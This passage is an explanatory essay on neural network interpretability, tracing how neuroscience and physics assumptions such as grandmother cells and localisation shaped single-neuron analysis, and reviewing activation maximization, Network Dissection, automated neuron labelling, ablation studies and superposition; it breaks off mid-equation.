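# Neuroscience and physics intuitions that misled newcomers to neural network interpretability

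## What newcomers from neuroscience and physics expected to find

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program does its task well. Because people don't set the weights by hand, they don't know in advance how a trained network gets from a photograph to the word "dog". Interpretability research tries to find out by examining the network's internals. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as an explanation of a model's outputs that people can follow and that draws on the model's input and internal structure. A good enough explanation might also let people predict what the model will do in untested situations.

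Some researchers came to neural network interpretability from neuroscience or physics, bringing assumptions that had worked well for brains, gases and magnets. Three of these shaped the field: that one neuron represents one concept, that each function has its own location, and that a few simple laws govern the whole network.

### How a layer computes

Each layer of a neural network takes the list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. Each entry in the new list is a neuron, or unit, and its value on a particular input is its activation. The network computes an activation by multiplying each incoming number by a weight, adding up the results and applying a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, many layers could do no more than a single layer can.

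In their course notes *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) work through a layer of three neurons that receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

| Neuron | Weights | Weighted sum | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34, −0.02, 1.01 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | −1.22, −0.03, 3.05 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 3 | −3.33, −4.50, −0.92 | −3.02 | 0 |

For neuron 1 the sum is (0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6), or about 0.67.

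The three activations, (0.67, 1.57, 0), mark a point in a space with one axis per neuron. These axes are called the neuron basis. The layer can also be described along other directions, each a weighted combination of the neurons. For instance, half of neuron 1 plus half of neuron 2 gives 1.12 here. A different input that produced (1.57, 0.67, 0) would also give 1.12, although the values of neurons 1 and 2 would be swapped. If the network represented fur along this direction, someone watching only neuron 1 would see a low value for one furry animal and a high value for another, and might well conclude that the layer had nothing to do with fur.

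The next layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of neuron activations, so it can use a direction as easily as a single neuron. But ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which is some reason to treat individual neurons as special. Much of the later dispute is about how strong that reason is.

The meaning of "neuron" varies a little between kinds of network. In convolutional networks, which process images, it usually means a filter that the network applies at every position in the image, producing a map of values rather than one number. In transformers, the design behind today's language models, it means a hidden unit in an MLP block, the part of each layer that works much like the example above.

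### The assumptions, stated precisely

"One neuron, one concept" means both that a neuron responds to one recognisable concept and nothing else, and that the concept depends on that neuron (or a few duplicates of it). A single activation is then enough to tell whether the concept is present. *An extension of the localist representation theory* reproduces a similar definition by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, in which each unit stands for a single familiar thing and plays no direct part in representing any other.

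Neuroscientists had decent reasons to expect this. Their electrodes recorded one cell, or a few, at a time, and the cells responded selectively to particular stimuli. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, adds that cells at later stages of visual processing responded to more complicated things than cells at earlier stages. If early cells detected edges and later ones detected shapes, it was easy to imagine cells that detected tables or individual people.

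The assumption about place holds that a small, identifiable part of the system performs a given function, so damaging that part harms the function and leaves most others alone. This assumption also came from neuroscience, where Barwich traces it to lesion studies, the discovery of columns of similar cells in the cortex, and recordings from the visual cortex of cats. "Place" can't mean quite the same thing in a network as in a brain, because reordering the neurons within an ordinary layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. In a network, it has to mean a small set of parts. The logic of the lesion experiment still carries over easily, since a researcher can switch off any part.

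Physicists expected to find simple laws, with short equations in a few measurable quantities describing how the system behaves and the details of individual parts mostly not mattering. The standard example is a gas in a sealed box, whose pressure rises in proportion to its absolute temperature. Physicists can predict the pressure without tracking any molecule because the molecules are nearly identical and so numerous that their averages hardly fluctuate. A network with billions of weights looks as if it might be similar, and the later discovery of scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's average error from its size, data and computing budget, encouraged the idea. The worry is that trained weights, unlike molecules, are not interchangeable. There was also a warning from within physics, in Philip Anderson's 1972 essay on emergence, which He and colleagues cite for the point that lower-level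 descriptions reveal little about how a network behaves.

Some of these intuitions were hard to reconcile with each other. If the details of the parts average out, no single neuron should matter much, which does not fit easily with the expectation of one neuron per concept. The physicist John Hopfield built a model of memory in 1982, by analogy with a type of disordered magnet, that stored each memory in the state of all the neurons together.

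### From the frog's eye to the grandmother cell

Engineers and neuroscientists were trading ideas about single cells long before anyone studied the inside of a modern network. In 1959 the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin and his associates told an audience of electrical engineers that the frog's retina has five classes of output cell, each responding to a different pattern in space and time. Horace Barlow pointed out in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969) that this amounted to "feature extraction", which people working on pattern recognition were coming to see as a necessary first step. Barlow had studied the same cells, and recalled that at first he did not believe much of what Lettvin's group reported.

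By 1972 Horace Barlow had become the best-known advocate of explaining the brain in terms of single cells. His paper of that year proposed a "neuron doctrine" for the psychology of perception, in the form of five propositions he called dogmas, which The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces. According to the first dogma, in its longer wording, a description of what one nerve cell does and how it and other cells influence each other is complete enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system. Another dogma links perception to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each matching an event about as complex as the meaning of a word. The vision scientist David Marr objected that the first dogma left out what problem the cells were solving. The words "small selection" matter just as much for the later history of interpretability, because Barlow expected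 several cells to be active for any percept, rather than just one.

The phrase "grandmother cell" began as a joke. In a lecture at MIT around 1969, Lettvin described a fictional Russian neurosurgeon who treats a man troubled by his difficult mother by removing every brain cell that represents her, and then moves on to grandmothers. Even in the joke, several thousand cells represent the mother. The name spread through the 1970s, partly for lack of anything better. David Hubel, whose recordings from the visual cortex had done much to make the idea plausible, doubted that such a cell existed but admitted, in a passage Barwich quotes, to having "no good alternative to offer".

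*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) then reported what looked like cells that each responded to a particular person. The researchers recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, and noted which ones made a cell fire. In a later session, they showed three to eight different views of each person, landmark, animal or object that had done so. One cell in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, fired to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and to almost nothing else among 87 pictures (it did not respond to her standing next to Brad Pitt). A cell in another patient fired to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her,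 Berry dressed as Catwoman, and her written name.

The team recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single cells and the rest were mixed signals from several cells. Of the 993 units, only 132 responded to at least one picture, and only 51 responded consistently across different views of the same subject. Eight of the 51 responded to two different subjects.

The researchers explicitly declined to claim "single neurons coding uniquely for discrete percepts", for three reasons. Some cells responded to more than one person or object. The sessions were short, so the pictures covered only a tiny part of what a patient could recognise. And the team found pictures that activated the cells using only ninety photographs, which would be very unlikely if each cell responded to just one person or object.

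In 2006 Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, a team that included three of the same researchers, turned that suspicion into a calculation. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* defines sparseness, *a*, as the fraction of all the things a person can recognise that make a given cell fire. If there are *U* such things, *a* is 1/*U* for a true grandmother cell and about 1/2 for a fully distributed code. If a cell fires to *s* of the *S* pictures shown, the likelihood of each value of *a* is proportional to *a*^*s* × (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*). The team extended this reasoning to whole sessions with many cells.

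A rough calculation shows why the grandmother cell hypothesis fails the test. A typical session had 42 units and 88 pictures. If a person recognises 20,000 things and each cell responds to exactly one, about 0.2 units should respond per session (42 × 88 / 20,000). The actual average was 7.9.

Waydo and colleagues used 34 sessions with 11 patients to estimate *a*, the fraction of objects a cell responds to, at roughly half a percent. For someone who recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, that means each cell responds to about 50 to 150 of them, and a typical picture activates about five million cells. They treat the estimate as an upper bound because they showed patients unusually familiar things and electrodes miss cells that stay silent. The estimate also assumes that these cells identify objects. If they signal familiarity instead, each might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds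 of things the memory system is tracking at the time, though a typical picture would still activate millions of cells.

### Codes spread over many neurons

By the time interpretability grew into a field, in the 2010s, most neuroscientists had stopped looking for one cell per concept. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues showed that cells in a monkey's motor cortex each fire for a broad range of arm movements, so the arm's direction can be determined from the combined activity of many cells but not from any single cell. This is called population coding. Work on "mixed selectivity" went further, describing cells that respond to combinations of things, such as a certain picture during a certain task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 study of the prefrontal cortex by Mattia Rigotti and colleagues, who could still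 decode the details of the task from the population after excluding the individually selective cells. Barlow and Bowers were both still defending versions of the grandmother cell in 2009, but theirs was a minority position.

Neural network researchers had their own, equally old version of the alternative. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described distributed representations, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each concept and each unit takes part in many concepts. Three on/off units can represent only three concepts if each concept gets its own unit, but they can form seven different patterns with at least one unit on. However, patterns can become ambiguous when concepts occur together. If "dog" is (1, 1, 0) and "cat" is (0, 1, 1), a picture with both may produce (1, 1, 1), which could be the pattern for something else. In the same two-volume work, Paul Smolensky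 treated such patterns as vectors, so that concepts and units provide two sets of axes for the same space, which is already the distinction between directions and the neuron basis.

The neuroscience that reached interpretability was therefore often an older or popular version. In 2021, OpenAI announced that it had found neurons responding to particular people and themes in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Fortune (2021), covering the announcement, reported that the 2005 study had found possible "grandmother" neurons that "fire in response to one very specific image or concept", a reading the 2005 researchers had rejected. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) was more careful. It opens with the Aniston and Berry cells, but distinguishes CLIP's neurons from grandmother neurons and notes that the vast majority of people CLIP recognises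 have no neuron of their own. OpenAI added in its announcement that it had looked for a "San Francisco" neuron without success, although CLIP can often recognise the city, and suggested that the information might lie along a direction instead.

### How much was really imported

The evidence that these assumptions came from outside is weaker than the usual story implies. It consists mostly of citations, borrowed methods and later self-criticism, such as Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos's complaint that the field relied too heavily on intuition. Citations can mislead about whether an idea came before a finding. Feucht and Bau describe the 2005 recordings as the inspiration for the CLIP paper, but the paper's author notes credit Gabriel Goh with first discovering the neurons and Nick Cammarata with drawing the connection to the brain, which then became the article's framing. The team seems more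 likely to have made the comparison after finding the neurons than to have started with a hypothesis from neuroscience.

Researchers still look for grandmother cells, neurons that respond almost exclusively to one concept. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, searched a model that makes predictions from tables of medical data and found moderately selective neurons but no grandmother cells. Hu and colleagues observe that research on image networks moved from selective single units to whole populations, as neuroscience had, even though researchers could have learned from that precedent. Habits imported from neuroscience would explain this, but so would the fact that one neuron is the easiest thing to look at first, in a brain or in a network.

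For physics there is even less evidence, and at this early stage it consists of little more than vocabulary ("phase transition", "toy model") and the training of the people who used it.

Not everyone who expected single neurons to be meaningful was a newcomer. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher by training, took inspiration from the Halle Berry cell for early work that found a neuron responding to cats. Others, such as Feucht and Bau, motivate the study of single neurons with an engineering argument rather than neuroscience: each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so it seems reasonable that each output might be a meaningful variable. Programmers would find this natural, because variables in a program usually mean something.

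## Reading one neuron at a time, and the tests of that method

Neurons don't come with labels, so through the 2010s researchers mostly inferred what each one meant from what made it fire. If a neuron in an image classifier fires on pictures of beds, someone who calls it "the bed neuron" could be making any of three claims: that it responds much more to some kinds of picture than to others, that "bed" accurately describes what those pictures share, or that the network depends on the neuron to recognise places with beds in them.

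One of these claims can be true while another is false. If the neuron fires just as strongly on sofas, it is selective but the label is wrong. If a dozen other neurons carry the same information, removing the neuron might change nothing even if the label is perfect. Researchers often tested one claim and drew conclusions about another, which caused much of the argument over single neurons.

### Finding what makes a neuron fire

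The simplest method is to run a large collection of images or sentences through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate the neuron, and look at the top ten or so. Neuroscientists used a similar method with photographs of Jennifer Aniston, but a researcher can show a network a million pictures instead of ninety.

Even a million pictures may not include whatever the neuron responds to most. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan proposed building the ideal input from scratch, a method now called activation maximization. Feucht and Bau write the objective as:

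*x*\* = argmax *h*(θ, *x*), over all *x* with ‖*x*‖ = ρ

Here *x* is the image, θ is the network's weights, which stay fixed, *h* is the activation of the chosen neuron, and ‖*x*‖ is the overall size of the pixel values, which must equal a fixed number ρ. Starting from a random image, the researcher calculates for every pixel whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the activation, adjusts all the pixels accordingly, and repeats. Without the limit on size, the procedure could often raise the activation just by making the image more intense. On a network trained to read handwritten digits, this method produced lines and curves for neurons in early layers and entire digits for neurons in late ones. Chris Olah and others later refined it, and the OpenAI Microscope website displayed the resulting images for all the units of several networks.

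A single image can be a poor summary of a neuron, though. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a neuron whose ideal image was a blend of a yellow dog and a bathtub, whichever image the procedure started from. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) repeats a more extreme example from Ferenc Huszár, a hypothetical neuron that responds to television static. Its ideal image may be a plain grey square, because that is the single most probable outcome of noise centred on grey, even though almost no real static looks like that.

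### Network Dissection

With both methods, a person still has to decide what the pictures have in common. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced that judgement with a score. They assembled a dataset called Broden, which labels the pixels that show each of 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and whole scenes. They then treated each unit of a convolutional network as if it were a detector for the pixels belonging to one of those concepts.

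For each unit *k*, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in all images. The regions above that level, enlarged to the size of the image, form the unit's mask, *M*. The pixels labelled with concept *c* form another mask, *L*. The score is the overlap between the two as a share of the area they cover together, known as intersection over union:

IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*|

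Both sums run over the images in the dataset. If a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and 500 pixels belong to both, the score is 500/2,000, or 0.25. A unit counts as a detector of its best-scoring concept if that concept's score is above 0.04.

That threshold is very low in one way, since two masks of the same size score 0.04 when only about 8 percent of each overlaps. But a mask scattered at random over half a percent of positions would score about 0.005 at most, and a concept that fills much of the picture can't score highly against a mask that is small by construction. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. Comparisons between networks are therefore more meaningful here than the share of units counted as detectors.

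Paid raters checked the labels on a version of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, that was trained to recognise scenes. For each unit, they saw the 15 image patches that activated it most and judged whether a phrase described most of them. They rated only units that people had already managed to describe.

| Layer of AlexNet | Units that people could describe | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
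|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels did worst in the first layer, where Broden's words for colours and textures often didn't fit. The method can't find a concept that is missing from its list.

### The neurons that made the method popular

The most famous discovery was the "cat neuron" of 2012. Quoc Le, Andrew Ng and colleagues trained a network on unlabelled images from YouTube and found neurons selective for cat faces and for human bodies. The network had about a billion weights and was trained on about ten million images, according to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which questioned this whole way of studying networks. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues found a "sentiment neuron"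 in a language model trained only to predict text. The neuron tracked whether a review was favourable.

Scene classifiers produced a larger and more systematic collection of describable units. These networks learn to tell scenes such as kitchens and coasts apart without labels for individual objects, yet one unit responded to table lamps. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, sorted AlexNet's describable units by type. In the first layer, 36 of the 57 responded to colour and two to objects, while in the fifth layer 114 of the 194 responded to objects.

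The training task strongly affected which detectors appeared. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on single objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects. A network trained to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors. When the team retrained an object-recognition network on scenes, a unit that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls. These results fit the idea that units come to represent whatever helps with the task, which is a weaker claim than that each thing in the world has its own fixed cell.

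In 2021, OpenAI's researchers found more abstract neurons in CLIP. Their main example was a Spider-Man neuron, which they identified by combining activation maximization with top-activating images. Feucht and Bau point out that training on captions forced CLIP to represent what a photograph and a drawing of the same character have in common. It is still surprising that one neuron would do so much of this. The comparison with the Halle Berry cell supports that idea less than it seems to, because Gabriel Kreiman, one of the researchers behind the 2005 recordings, has come to doubt that line of work.

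### Are neurons better than other directions?

All of these discoveries started from neurons, so they couldn't show that neurons were the right thing to study. Szegedy and colleagues tested this in 2013. The usual method finds the images with the highest value of ⟨φ(*x*), *e*⟩, where φ(*x*) is the list of activations in a layer and *e* picks out one neuron. They replaced *e* with a random direction that mixed all the neurons, and looked at the top images for that direction.

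The images for random directions seemed to have just as much in common. In a network that reads digits, one random direction picked out 2s with a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results on photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the space of activations as a whole contains the meaning, and that individual neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting it. They based this on a few rows of pictures that they judged by eye.

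Bau and colleagues answered this in 2017 with a rotation test. They took the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer and applied a random rotation, which replaces the neuron axes with new axes at right angles to each other, each a mixture of all the neurons. The rotation loses no information, because reversing it before the next layer restores the original values exactly. Network Dissection found 80 percent fewer distinct concepts along the new axes than along the old ones. If meaning were spread evenly over all directions, it should have found about as many. The count fell further as the angle of rotation grew.

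The longer paper repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and found that interpretability dropped in both. It also tested whether later layers depend on the neuron basis. The team froze AlexNet's lower layers, rotated their output, and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.7 percent, compared with 51.9 percent without the rotation. The network could classify scenes about as well from the rotated axes, although a person could interpret far fewer of them.

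Zhou, Bau and colleagues also found a likely reason why the 2013 comparison had shown no difference between single units and random mixtures of units. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a random mixture looked very consistent, but the mixture scored lower over the whole dataset than the best single unit. Anyone who looked only at the top images would have missed this difference.

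I think the rotation test shows that a neuron in these networks is easier to interpret than a typical direction. It doesn't show that neurons are the best directions available, because a random direction mixes all the neurons together and is therefore a weak baseline. A direction chosen for a good reason might be much easier to interpret.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, tested a stronger alternative to neurons in AlexNet, principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, and each later one captures the most remaining variation while staying at right angles to the others. The team compared the most important components with the most important neurons, using two measures of how completely each set accounted for what the network does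 and a user study of how easily people could understand them. The components gave a more complete account and were easier to understand. A few of them also captured much of the variation in activity, whereas a researcher using neurons would have to study every one.

This finding is compatible with the 2017 result because principal components are not random. But it is evidence about one old image classifier, and in late 2025 researchers again began to dispute whether single neurons are a good unit for interpreting language models.

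### One neuron with three meanings

Looking only at top examples caused more trouble in language models. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a Google language model that can summarise a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They looked at the sentences that gave the highest values for one of these numbers, which they called neuron 221.

The top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described people taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each list alone would have justified a confident label, but the three labels were unrelated.

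To find out how common this was, the team showed people sets of ten sentences without telling them where the sets came from. The sets were top sentences for a neuron, top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. A pattern counted only if two people found it. By that standard, 80 percent of the sets from neurons had a pattern, as did 82 percent of the sets from random directions and 14 percent of the random sets. Across four datasets, neurons had an average of about 2.5 different patterns each.

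This happens because BERT represents each sentence as a point in a space with 768 axes, where sentences on similar subjects sit close together and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other, and so to be similar. In the same way, the ten easternmost towns in mainland France are all in Alsace, and many have half-timbered houses, but "east" doesn't mean half-timbered houses. The ten easternmost towns in mainland Spain are mostly seaside places in Catalonia. The direction and the pattern are both real, but the pattern comes from what happens to lie at the edge of one dataset.

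People readily see patterns, which made things worse. One annotator found a pattern in 56 percent of the directions, and another found an average of 1.6 patterns per direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found some directions with a consistent meaning. For 1.9 percent of the word-neuron pairs they checked, the word became steadily more common or steadily less common as the neuron's activation rose in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance. But top examples were a bad way to find these directions, because a sentence usually involves several concepts and a reader can't tell which one put it at the top of the list.

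This result shows that a pattern in the top ten is very weak evidence for a label. The similar rates for neurons and random directions don't show that the two are equally meaningful. Szegedy and colleagues had got the same result for images with the same kind of test, and a score over the whole dataset then revealed a large difference. The result also may not extend to the hidden units of an MLP block. The 768 numbers are the output of BERT's final layer, where no function like ReLU acts on each one separately, so there was less reason to expect them to be meaningful.

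### Labelling every neuron with GPT-4

By 2023 language models were good enough to write labels themselves. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

1. Run about 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation on every token (a word or part of a word).
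2. Show GPT-4 the texts with the highest activations and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the explanation, without the activations, to another copy of GPT-4 and ask it to predict the activation on each token of a text.
4. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Predictions based on a perfect understanding of a neuron would score 1, and useless predictions about 0. The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and scores fell in later layers. In its summary of the project, OpenAI reported just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 and acknowledged that most of these were "not very interesting".

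The low scores had several possible causes, so they don't prove that the neurons had no clear meaning. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, although people's explanations scored poorly too. Explanations were often too broad. Some neurons may respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because of superposition (storing more features than a layer has dimensions), and no short phrase would fit them. OpenAI also suggested that a neuron might represent a single concept that people have no word for.

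One comparison does suggest that the neurons were part of the problem. The team used the same scoring method to search for other directions that were easier to explain, alternately writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to match it. In layer 10, these directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the neurons. The comparison favoured the directions, because the team had optimised them for the same score it reported, but it showed that the layer contained directions that GPT-4 could explain well.

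### Testing the best labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, asked whether even the best labels were accurate. They randomly sampled 300 of the about 1,700 neurons (0.6 percent of the total) that scored at least 0.8.

They took each label to claim that the neuron fires on everything the label describes and that it fires on nothing else, and they tested the two claims separately. To test the first, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put them into sentences. The neuron fired on 64 percent of them. To test the second, they searched a large body of text for passages where the neuron fired, and only 50 percent of those fitted the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one labelled as responding to four-digit years fired on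 "1959" but not on "2003".

Such labels could score 0.8 or more because the original score used only ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The top five texts will all contain "2000", and if one text in a hundred contains "2001", there is about a 5 percent chance that any of the random five will expose the mistake. The label can therefore get a perfect score even though the neuron doesn't fire on half of what the label covers. Within the sample, higher scores from GPT-4 didn't go with greater accuracy (the correlation was −0.1).

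Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL used the neurons as the labels implied. They chose tasks that the model could do perfectly, such as completing "The year after 2023 is", and used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another. If a neuron carried the year, copying its value from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should have made the model answer "2001". They found no evidence that the neurons worked this way.

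A negative result for one neuron doesn't prove much, because other neurons might also encode the year, and another of their measurements makes this quite likely. They trained simple classifiers to recognise a label's concept from neuron activations, and scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. With a single neuron, the one with the right label scored 0.60 and a random one scored 0.29. With 16 neurons, those with the most relevant labels scored 0.73 and random ones from the same layer scored 0.69, meaning that much of the information was available almost anywhere in the layer.

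Later systems tried to fix the reliance on top examples. A team led by Tamar Rott Shaham and Sarah Schwettmann developed MAIA, which lets a language model run its own experiments on image networks. The model can generate a picture, edit it, see how the neuron's activation changes and revise its explanation. When the team tested MAIA on artificial neurons with known meanings, human judges slightly preferred its labels to those written by people. This partly addresses the problem of inaccurate labels, but an accurate label doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the neuron. Hu and colleagues stress this distinction between information that a network represents and information that it uses.

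### Does the network depend on its selective neurons?

The direct way to test for dependence is ablation, which means switching a neuron off and measuring the damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, combined this with a measure of selectivity borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ<sub>max</sub> − μ<sub>rest</sub>) / (μ<sub>max</sub> + μ<sub>rest</sub>)

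Here μ<sub>max</sub> is the neuron's average activation on the class it responds to most, and μ<sub>rest</sub> is its average over all other classes. A neuron that averages 4 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 3/5, or 0.6. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that fires for only one class scores 1.

The team measured every unit's selectivity in three networks, then set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's error rose. If the networks relied mainly on selective units, removing those should have raised the error most. In a small network that reads digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes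 of object, removing selective units again did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and Barrett (2018) conclude in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones.

Morcos and colleagues went further and suggested that highly selective units might harm a network, and that methods based on studying them might be misleading. Part of their evidence was that networks that had only memorised their training data lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks that had learned something general. They also found that batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, made networks more robust to losing units while making the units less selective.

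The negative correlation on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence against reading neurons one at a time than it appears. It came almost entirely from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Early units also tended to be less selective and more important. A unit that detects edges, for example, helps with nearly every class, so it gets a low selectivity score even if it is easy to recognize as an edge detector. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features in general.

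Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued that total accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a version of AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

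Other units behaved like the bed unit. Removing a waterfall unit cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, and removing any one of more than half the units in the fifth layer cut accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop among 365 classes will tend to be sizeable by chance, so the team repeated the experiment with random directions as a control. Removing a neuron did more concentrated damage than removing a random direction. The team agreed with Morcos and colleagues that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to the overall damage from removing it, but found that selectivity helped predict damage to the worst-hit class.

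The strength of this second relationship is less clear. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) also looked at the worst-hit class and found only a weak correlation with selectivity, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, while many others were unimportant. So a neuron's selectivity is not enough to tell whether the network relies on it.

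Networks also usually depended on several units to recognize a class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed the units whose loss most hurt accuracy on a class, one after another. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five units and more than 40 after ten. Training also affected how widely the network spread the information. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, greatly reduced the damage from removing any one unit, but it also reduced the number of readable units in that layer.

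Feucht and Bau summarise *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), which provided some of the best causal evidence for readable units. Removing a "snow" unit from a scene classifier cut its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percent. In a network that generated pictures of churches, switching off twenty "tree" units removed more than half of the area covered by trees. Switching on "door" units added doors to buildings but not to the sky. These experiments tested whether a unit's label predicted how changing the unit would affect the output, which is much stronger evidence for the label than a set of similar pictures that activate the unit. The tree result also suggests a limit to reading one unit at a time, because switching off twenty units together still left about half of the trees.

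In language models, the results were mixed. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2019 study in which removing the sentiment neuron had little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. Another 2019 study found that removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes another limit of ablation. Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit that the rest of the network has learned to work with, but not whether the network needed to develop selective units at all. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos trained image networks with a penalty for class selectivity. The networks didn't need selectivity to perform well, and reducing it sometimes improved their accuracy. This is strong evidence that selective neurons are often optional for image classifiers. But a network that has developed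 a bed neuron may still use it to recognise bedrooms, even if it could have done without one.

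## Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Some neurons are hard to label because they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 (number 55 in layer 4e) in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that the neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

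Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that the three have something subtle in common, such as headlights looking a bit like eyes. Activation maximization had produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some shape that all three share. This is decent evidence, though a person still had to judge that the parts were unrelated, and researchers reopened the question in 2026, as a later section describes.

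Neurons that respond to unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they make it much harder to work out what the connections in a network do. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, a single weight connects 25 pairs of meanings, so nobody can interpret the weight in terms of just one pair.

Olah and colleagues also found a clue about where such neurons come from. A neuron in layer 4c detects cars using weights that respond to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron, and the information about cars is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had therefore separated cars from dogs before mixing them together. The team called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, because a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

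Sanjeev Arora and colleagues partly anticipated this idea in 2018. They proved that, under a simple model of how people produce text, the vector for an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors for its senses.

### A network whose features are known

According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. This is hard to test on InceptionV1 because nobody has a complete list of the features it represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues avoided this problem by training tiny networks on artificial data whose features they chose themselves.

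The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to reconstruct it:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*<sup>T</sup>*h* + *b*)

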